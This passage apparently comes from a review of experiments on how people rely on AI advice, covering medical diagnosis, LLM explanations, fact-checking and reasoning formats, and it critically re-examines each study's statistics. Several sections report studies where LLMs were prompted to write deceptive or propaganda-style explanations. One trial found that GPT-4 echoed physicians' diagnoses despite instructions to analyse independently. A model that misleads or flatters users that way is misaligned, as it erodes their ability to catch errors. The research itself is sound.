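In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use these results to argue that medical AI should show physicians its accuracy on similar past cases. They call this information especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident, but the original results don't support that. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that for half of the AI's errors, both the confidence score and the similar-case accuracy were misleadingly high. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw either figure followed the AI more often on these errors and less often on errors where the figure was low. Similar-case accuracy misled people slightly less than confidence scores did, but the difference was not significant.

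Physicians may also respond differently from the participants, who had no special knowledge of the task and learned after every decision whether they had been right. That feedback could have taught the participants how far to trust the figures, and physicians rarely get it so quickly. A hospital would also need many past cases with confirmed diagnoses to calculate accuracy for similar patients, and it may not have enough for rare diseases. The results justify testing similar-case accuracy on physicians, but they don't show that it would help them.

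### Making people think first

A warning that advice may be unreliable still lets people accept it at a glance. Cognitive forcing interrupts quick judgements so that people have to think a decision through. Hospitals already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 participants. They tried three designs:

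- Update: people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: the AI's suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to swap the meal's main source of carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. It missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals and suggested replacing something else. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

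| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

People could have caught the AI's errors by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph. But when the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, only 8% of answers were right, which suggests that most people didn't check.

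Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI did even better. It did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so cognitive forcing probably also made people reject some right advice. On these rough figures, it would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time.

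Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task harder. They also trusted these systems slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though those differences could be due to chance. A more telling result is that the more people trusted or liked the system they had used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose the system its staff preferred could therefore make over-reliance worse.

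The benefit also depended on whether people enjoy demanding mental work. Among those who do, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best substitute, from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people commit to an answer over having them wait.

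### How a clinician's answer can sway the AI

Committing first has a further drawback when the AI is an LLM, because the LLM may adapt its opinion to the clinician's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues encountered this problem with a customised GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They instructed it to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and point out where the two disagreed and what was wrong with each diagnosis.

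Seventy American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned them either to see the AI's analysis before giving their own, or to answer first and revise after seeing it. Graders scored their diagnoses, supporting evidence and next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (first answers of those who later saw the AI's analysis) | 75% |
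| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between physicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is weak evidence against making physicians commit first, because the researchers planted no errors and deferring to an AI this accurate usually helps. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%.

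The researchers then examined 58 cases to see how independent GPT-4's analysis was. When physicians had answered first, its list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard the physician's answer, but its input included that answer. A physician who has made a mistake may therefore get a second opinion that repeats it. A better design would have the AI analyse the case before the physician enters anything, and keep the result hidden until the physician has answered.

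Everett and colleagues credit the customised design for the improvement in scores. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 had not significantly improved physicians' scores. But the new trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4. Its participants were also more experienced with generative AI: 8% were using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Physicians who answered first also got a second look at every case, which might have helped even without AI.

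### Advice during the consultation

Some assistants make suggestions while the physician is still talking to the patient, which leaves the physician no time to commit to a diagnosis first. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested one such assistant in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. In a random selection of these consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with short reasons.

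In the remaining consultations, the assistant generated suggestions but didn't show them, so the researchers could measure how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations when suggestions were shown and 40.4% when they were hidden. The adjusted difference was 17.0 points, but the interval includes zero (−2.7 to 36.8). Counting all of the 56.9% as over-reliance would seriously exaggerate it, because physicians often made the same mistakes without seeing the advice.

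When the AI's suggestion was right, the published counts show that physicians' first diagnoses matched it in 82% of consultations with the display and 64% without, a rise of about 18 points. The display seems to have increased agreement by about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. However, physicians without the display disagreed with wrong suggestions more often than with right ones, which left more room for agreement to rise.

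At least one of up to three diagnoses was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. But the cases were unusually difficult, and the physicians could not use reference sources. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Time and liability

Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer. Thorough checking would take far more time. According to Ashoo (2026) in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter article, the physician must confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the particular patient. Looking up a citation is quick, but judging the conclusion may mean redoing the reasoning, in which case the AI has saved little work.

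Higher stakes do not necessarily make people check more carefully either. Ashoo reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, though, so a missed error could not have harmed a patient.

The threat of a lawsuit may give physicians a reason to check AI advice. American medical boards adopted a policy in 2024 that holds physicians accountable for harm from their use of AI. But in experiments with mock juries, physicians also ran a legal risk by overruling the AI (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked people to judge two imaginary malpractice cases and published the results in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed a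 brain bleed that caused permanent damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the problem. Agreeing with the AI therefore gives a radiologist some legal protection, even when both are wrong. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm gets no comparable benefit, because no patient is injured and there is usually no lawsuit. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order needless scans to protect themselves.

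This pressure discourages physicians from overruling the AI, but not necessarily from checking it. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a physician's legal risk, if the physician has time. Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, perhaps because they understood that it often raises false alarms. These were mock juries, and few court decisions exist to show whether real juries would do the same.

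In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Such laws could make physicians less afraid to overrule an AI they believe is wrong. But if the laws also protected physicians who accepted wrong advice without checking it, they would remove one incentive to check.

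## The same prediction explained in more and less persuasive words

Besides adding warnings or delays, developers can change the AI's argument itself, because an LLM can justify the same answer in plain or forceful language. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe et al., 2026) tests whether the wording affects how well people decide.

The study had 320 participants, recruited online. Half judged whether a person in the United States earned more than $108,000 a year, using facts such as occupation and hours worked. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, using facts such as study time and absences. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right in roughly 74% of the income cases and 68% of the school cases. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

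### Three ways to argue for a prediction

A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. For the others, Marusich and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same facts each time and changed only the final instruction:

- Neutral: explain the prediction.
- Mildly persuasive: explain it briefly in "a persuasive style".
- Extremely persuasive: explain it briefly in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

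In one school case, both parents had finished high school but gone no further. The mildly persuasive text described this as an obstacle the student was overcoming. The extremely persuasive text presented it as proof that the family valued education, and called any doubt about the student "a baseless attack". The three kinds of text had similar average lengths and reading levels, and software that scores persuasive language confirmed that their styles differed.

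The researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions. Its accuracy was therefore the same for every style of explanation, unlike in the radiology trial.

The texts discussed only facts that were already on the screen, so they gave readers no new evidence. Even the neutral ones argued for GPT-4o's answer.

### More reliance, but no more accuracy

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive texts to raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance, measured as the share of predictions people followed, did differ, but it was highest with the neutral text.

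People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with bare predictions (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance (p = 0.09). With extremely persuasive explanations, reliance was closer to the level for bare predictions. The researchers report no significant difference between any other pair of conditions.

The paper shows the averages only in charts, but its test statistics imply that neutral explanations raised reliance by about 0.45 standard deviations and mildly persuasive ones by about 0.37. If people's reliance rates varied only as much as chance would produce over 20 decisions, a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, then neutral explanations raised reliance by about 4.5 points, or roughly one extra prediction accepted in every 20.

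Reliance can rise by about that much without changing accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and the reader rejects 10 of its right predictions and 10 of its wrong ones. An explanation then persuades the reader to accept two of the rejected right predictions and two of the rejected wrong ones.

| | Bare prediction | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 70) | 60 | 62 |
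| Wrong predictions accepted (of 30) | 20 | 22 |
| All predictions accepted | 80 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

More persuasive wording raises acceptance by 2.9 points for right predictions and 6.7 points for wrong ones. Since 70% of the predictions are right, the net effect is 0.7 × 2.9 − 0.3 × 6.7, or about zero.

Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis. People who saw predictions without explanations accepted right ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, so the gap narrowed. The researchers interpret this as weaker discernment but report no significance test for it. In the example, the gap also narrows, from 19 points to 15, although the explanation persuades the same fraction of doubters whether the AI is right or wrong. A narrower gap can therefore mean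 that readers became more willing to agree without becoming worse at judging arguments.

Two other exploratory results count against the persuasive texts. People took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive ones, though their times varied widely. Timing started only after the whole text had appeared, word by word, so it missed some of the time people spent on every explanation. About 23% of people who saw either persuasive style scored higher than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw neutral explanations or only the prediction, but this difference was not statistically significant.

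### What 80 people per condition could detect

With 80 people in each condition and a standard deviation of 10 points, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 4.4 points, so the experiment could have detected a large benefit or harm. The reported statistics imply that average accuracy differed by no more than about 2.6 points between any two conditions.

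If explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions by 4.5 points each, the net gain with an AI that was right 70% of the time would be 0.7 × 4.5 − 0.3 × 4.5, or 1.8 points. The experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a gain of that size. The result is therefore consistent with a small overall benefit, a small overall harm, or gains and losses that cancel exactly.

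The results for the extremely persuasive texts are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o was instructed to use bad logic as well as propaganda. Readers may have resisted the exaggerated tone, noticed the poor reasoning, or found it odd for a prediction tool to address them as "Ladies and gentlemen". They may also have learned to discount such texts when the feedback showed that a confident argument had been wrong. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary persuasiveness alone. In this experiment, combining propaganda with bad logic did not raise reliance above the level seen with a neutral explanation, but a forceful and well-reasoned argument might have.

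### Misleading explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) looked at logic more directly. The researchers asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI label each headline true or false, wrongly about half the time, and could revise their rating. Roughly half of the participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early LLM, usually in a sentence or two. To produce misleading explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete phrases such as "This is TRUE because" for false headlines.

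The table gives the average final ratings, calculated from the paper's regression.

| | Label alone | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, right label | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, wrong label | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, right label | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, wrong label | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Explanations moved ratings towards the truth by an average of 0.11 points when the label was right, and away from it by 0.25 points when the label was wrong. These effects would cancel out if about 69% of labels were right (0.25 / (0.11 + 0.25)). That is close to GPT-4o's accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, although the two studies measured different things.

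Danry and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. Misleading explanations changed ratings of false headlines by 0.68 points, while honest ones changed them by 0.39. For true headlines, the changes were 0.94 points after misleading explanations and 0.54 after honest ones. The researchers suggest that misleading explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is.

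As with the medical students, part of the difference arises because beliefs had further to move when the explanation was misleading. If people moved almost entirely in the direction of the AI's label, these figures imply that they began at about 2.0 on false headlines and 3.25 on true ones. On false headlines, honest explanations produced a larger share of the possible change than misleading ones (39% against 23%), while on true headlines misleading explanations produced the larger share (42% against 31%).

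An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes another 610 people who judged trivia. Wrong labels changed beliefs about trivia more than beliefs about headlines, and adding misleading explanations to the trivia labels had no significant further effect. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading.

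### Whether bad logic weakens an explanation

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its reasons are true. According to one false headline, Anthony Fauci, then a senior American health official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. GPT-3's supporting explanation was that he had received honours for his HIV research. That argument is invalid because a person can receive honours without winning a Nobel Prize.

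On false headlines, ratings were 0.92 points higher after valid misleading explanations than after valid honest ones. For invalid explanations, the difference was 0.57 points, about 38% smaller (p = 0.02). More than half of the difference remained, so Danry and colleagues overstate the result when they write that invalid explanations of false headlines had no effect. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference.

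Even the result for false headlines is uncertain, because there were only 11 of them, four with valid misleading explanations and seven with invalid ones. The seven included some far-fetched stories, such as the hanging of former vice president Dick Cheney at Guantanamo Bay, which people might have doubted however good the argument was. The paper describes the analysis as limited to people who saw explanations, but its results table counts 11,780 ratings, the total for both groups. If the analysis included people who saw only labels, some of the apparent effect of logic must come from the headlines themselves.

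Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but they did not test such training. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting misleading explanations.

### Length and stated certainty

Marusich and colleagues kept the length of explanations roughly constant, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied it. In its main test of wording, 179 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers contained only a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and were typically about 9 words long. Others included a short explanation (24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115 words). The answers also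 varied in how much certainty they expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure).

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without reasons, and most confident when the explanations were long. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would be more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no reasons, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence scores, which participants did not see, would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

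A longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words, but the extra reasons did not help readers recognise correct answers. In the earlier paper by Danry and colleagues, length had the opposite effect on true headlines. Each additional ten words in a misleading explanation left people about 0.3 points more inclined to believe the headline, perhaps because a longer argument gave them more to object to. Length made no difference on false headlines. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

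The LLM's stated certainty strongly affected readers' confidence, whichever model wrote the answer. To test a possible improvement, Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that the LLM sounded unsure when that confidence was low. With these responses, people would rate a right answer above a wrong one 65% to 69% of the time, up from 59% to 60% with the models' ordinary explanations.

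The researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" using the same responses, which probably makes the result look better than it is. But they found a similar improvement with another 81 people, after having the LLMs rewrite their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain. The reasons stayed largely the same, so this is good evidence that the wording itself matters.

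Better judgement of the AI's answers did not lead to better final answers on the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find the right option when they doubted the AI's answer. When participants overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

### Which features matter

Of the features in these three studies, stated certainty has the clearest effect. It can make readers more confident in any answer, but it helps them judge the answer only if the LLM sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, however, the extremely persuasive texts combined great certainty with exaggerated rhetoric, and people relied on them no more than on neutral explanations.

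Longer explanations can also raise readers' confidence without improving their judgement, but the effect may depend on how long the explanations were to begin with. Steyvers and colleagues compared answers ranging from a single sentence to a long paragraph, while the misleading explanations of headlines were all short.

The evidence that logical validity matters is weaker. To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to a valid or an invalid argument for the same headline, with both arguments matched in tone and length.

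## How much reasoning and evidence to show people who check AI answers

An AI system can let readers draw their own conclusions from evidence, such as a quotation from a web page, instead of arguing for its answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several amounts of evidence and reasoning to find which helped people most.

### Checking sentences the AI was unsure about

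The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people recruited online to rate whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the right answer for all 1,918 sentences. The AI assistant was an LLM that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict as the assistant's confidence score.

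The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the average rater on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored only 60.5%, while the majority vote of unaided raters scored 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed sending these 280 sentences to people and letting the AI decide the rest. They then tested which parts of the assistant's output would help, showing each display to about 70 raters.

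The table shows the average rater's accuracy on the 280 sentences. "AI right" and "AI wrong" refer to the assistant's verdict, even where raters did not see it. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's averages and regression results.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
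| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| All of these and the confidence score | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

The full output improved raters' accuracy most when the AI was right and reduced it most when the AI was wrong. Although the output carried several warnings that it could be misleading, raters still lost about 16 points on the sentences the AI got wrong. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly higher than without help.

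Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They raised it by 8 points when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results, or two outputs arguing opposite sides, did about as well as those without help, and Jain and colleagues suggest they may have ignored the material. The opposed outputs contained twice as much text as any other display, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

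Quotations may have caused no harm because they were often sound even when the verdict was wrong. The assistant could find the right passage but misread it, and a rater who saw only the passage could read it correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified sentences by the final verdict, not by the quality of the evidence.

The advantage of quotations over the other displays is less certain than their advantage over no help. Quotations did significantly better than the opposed outputs and a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the full output. There is also no sharp boundary between displays that mislead and displays that don't. The verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. The researchers also tested the verdict alone and displays without any verdict. One of these lowered accuracy almost as much, but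 the effect narrowly missed significance.

### Money and practice

In the maze experiments, over-reliance fell when a correct answer earned more money. Jain and colleagues also rewarded accuracy, doubling the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), so the bonus probably made them try harder. But it did not reduce the harm from showing raters the AI's full output. This fits Fok and Weld's view that extra care helps only if the explanation gives readers a way to check the answer, although these raters could also search the web.

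Practice had a larger effect. When the same pool of raters returned for a later round, their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with its confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

One of the paper's main results is harder to interpret because the raters who saw quotations took part later, and many had done the task before. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and unaided people judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people saw quotations. In the final round, when both groups came from the pool of practised raters, accuracy was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Most of the two-point improvement may therefore have come from practice.

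### Two likely answers, or part of the task

Rishub Jain also led *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a wider range of tasks. Lay people answered questions about long texts, science and facts they could look up, solved reasoning puzzles, and judged whether an AI assistant was being deceptive. The researchers tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident.

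One group saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks and answered them. People had to give their own answers to the subtasks where its confidence was low, and GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. The table shows the accuracy of individual responses on 122 questions.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All |
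|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Delegated subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this imbalance evidence of over-reliance. Quotations produced the same pattern in the earlier study, with a clear gain when the AI was right and a small, uncertain one when it was wrong, but the researchers in that study called the pattern ideal.

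Accuracy alone doesn't show which description fits here, because people without help were right on only 19.3% of the questions the AI got wrong and so had few correct answers to lose. Better evidence of over-reliance is that people with help adopted one of the AI's two suggestions on those questions 61% of the time, and were right less often when they did (22.0%) than when they rejected both (28.9%). There is only weak evidence that the help worked better when the AI was right than when it was wrong, since the two gains differ by about 1.7 standard errors.

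Delegating subtasks did not produce the imbalance, but it did not significantly improve accuracy in either case. Xu and colleagues suggest that it avoided over-reliance because people did not see the model's answers, but they also describe a display that showed each subtask with the AI's proposed answer and a confidence label. A simpler explanation is that the method gave people little help to rely on.

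How well delegation worked depended on whether the question could be divided. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long texts, though there were only 16 of them. On the 17 questions about deceptive assistants, accuracy fell to zero. GPT-5-mini had created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so people could answer every subtask correctly without considering whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

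The researchers also read the cases in which two suggestions had helped or misled people. Suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for example by giving readers of a long text something specific to look for. Suggestions misled people on tedious questions, where accepting one saved a lot of work. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right, much as the radiologists did with ranked lists.

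Both studies used the AI's confidence to choose which questions people should check. In the questions about deceptive assistants, that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning and evidence shown to reviewers cannot help them catch mistakes in answers they are never asked to check.

### When the answer comes before the research

The raters in Jain's study could look at quotations without knowing the AI's verdict, but in many real situations people already know it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in that position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers suspected that someone who knows an AI is usually right would look for reasons to agree with it.

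Their questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered them from general knowledge. The AI answered 75% correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Accuracy across both groups rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

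Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. When the model was wrong, they were more accurate than people who had not read the arguments, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Their caution also made their calibration worse, because the other group's greater confidence in the model was usually justified.

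Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 cases in which people answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and defended it. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions helps people check a weak model, but it will not work on one that is consistently wrong.

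The second experiment gave people much more time and let them consult outside evidence. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

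| | People | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and reasoning | 53 (approx.) | 74% |
| The same, with a list of points to research | 53 (approx.) | 73% |
| Online research without AI | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | | 75% |

People who spent roughly 16 hours each on research were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone, and the list of points didn't help either. Experts who reviewed the lists judged that only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the rest may have wasted people's time.

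After researching a question, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may have found support for one of GPT-4's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion. In the Lojban questions, for example, an answer could translate most of a sentence correctly but get the decisive word wrong. Checking the easy words would then make the answer look more reliable than it was.

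But the experiment cannot show that seeing the answer first caused the problem. The researchers did not have anyone research the questions before seeing GPT-4's answer, and on questions this hard, even unbiased research may lead people to the wrong conclusion. The group without AI provides some evidence that seeing the answer first did hurt, because its two best members scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. But two others scored only 50% and 58%, and the researchers recruited this small group separately, so its members may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

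### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the AI's verdict and the evidence on the same screen in *Show me the evidence*, which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5, a medium-sized open model. The verdict was right on half the claims. Participants could click to read the two documents the model had based each verdict on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

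One group saw no further explanation, a second read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation pointed to passages in the documents. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict quoted a passage saying that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less", which a reader could find in the document.

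| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, so the experiment did not detect any increase in over-reliance from the explanations, though it could have missed a modest one. The 4-point rise in use of wrong verdicts has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, assuming people's choices varied only as much as chance would produce. Explanations of the verdict raised acceptance of right and wrong verdicts by similar amounts, as you would expect if they had a small persuasive effect.

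An earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer danger in fluent explanations, which misled people when the model was mistaken. Jain and colleagues note that passages retrieved from other sources did not cause over-reliance. Readers in Warren's experiment always had the documents as well as the explanation, which may be why the explanations did less harm. To test this, the experiment would have needed a group that could not open the documents.

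Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links. Placing the evidence on the same screen probably helped, though participants also had five minutes per claim and little else to do.

Explanations reduced this checking. Without them, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that people often got enough information from the explanation, either alone or with one document. Opening fewer documents saves time when the explanation is accurate, but someone who relies on the explanation alone will not notice if it misrepresents a document or leaves something out.

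Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge a document's reliability by its style. Several treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An AI that selects passages could therefore mislead readers with real quotations, by choosing ones that look authoritative or omitting conflicting ones.

The design of the task limits what we can conclude from these figures about decisions. In an early version, participants had to judge whether each claim was true, and they mostly read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question to make them pay attention to it. Participants then declined to use about a quarter of the right verdicts, but choosing more research had no downside for them, whereas a newsroom would have to pay someone to do it.

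### Steps in which people can find an error

Quotations can help with factual claims, but the answer to an arithmetic or logic problem depends on the reasoning. A reader then has to find the step that went wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of the steps makes this easier. They had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning, and present each solution in six formats:

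- Direct answer: little or no working.
- Chain-of-thought: one sequence of steps.
- Majority chain: a chain-of-thought whose answer GPT-5 reached most often in repeated attempts, with the level of agreement.
- Plan and solution: a plan, followed by the steps that carry it out.
- Ordered subproblems: a series of smaller questions, each building on the last.
- Template: a general method, then its application to the problem.

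The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for errors, rated the solutions, and named the format they preferred. Five of them saw no difference between the formats.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms in correct solutions | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
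|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Chain-of-thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority chain | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan and solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but are better at checking plain chains-of-thought. The preference was slight, with 13 people choosing the plan and 11 the chain-of-thought. The difference in finding errors was much larger, with people locating 95.5% of the planted errors in a chain-of-thought but only 57.1% in a plan with its solution. A plan may make a solution look orderly while giving the reader two places to search for each mistake.

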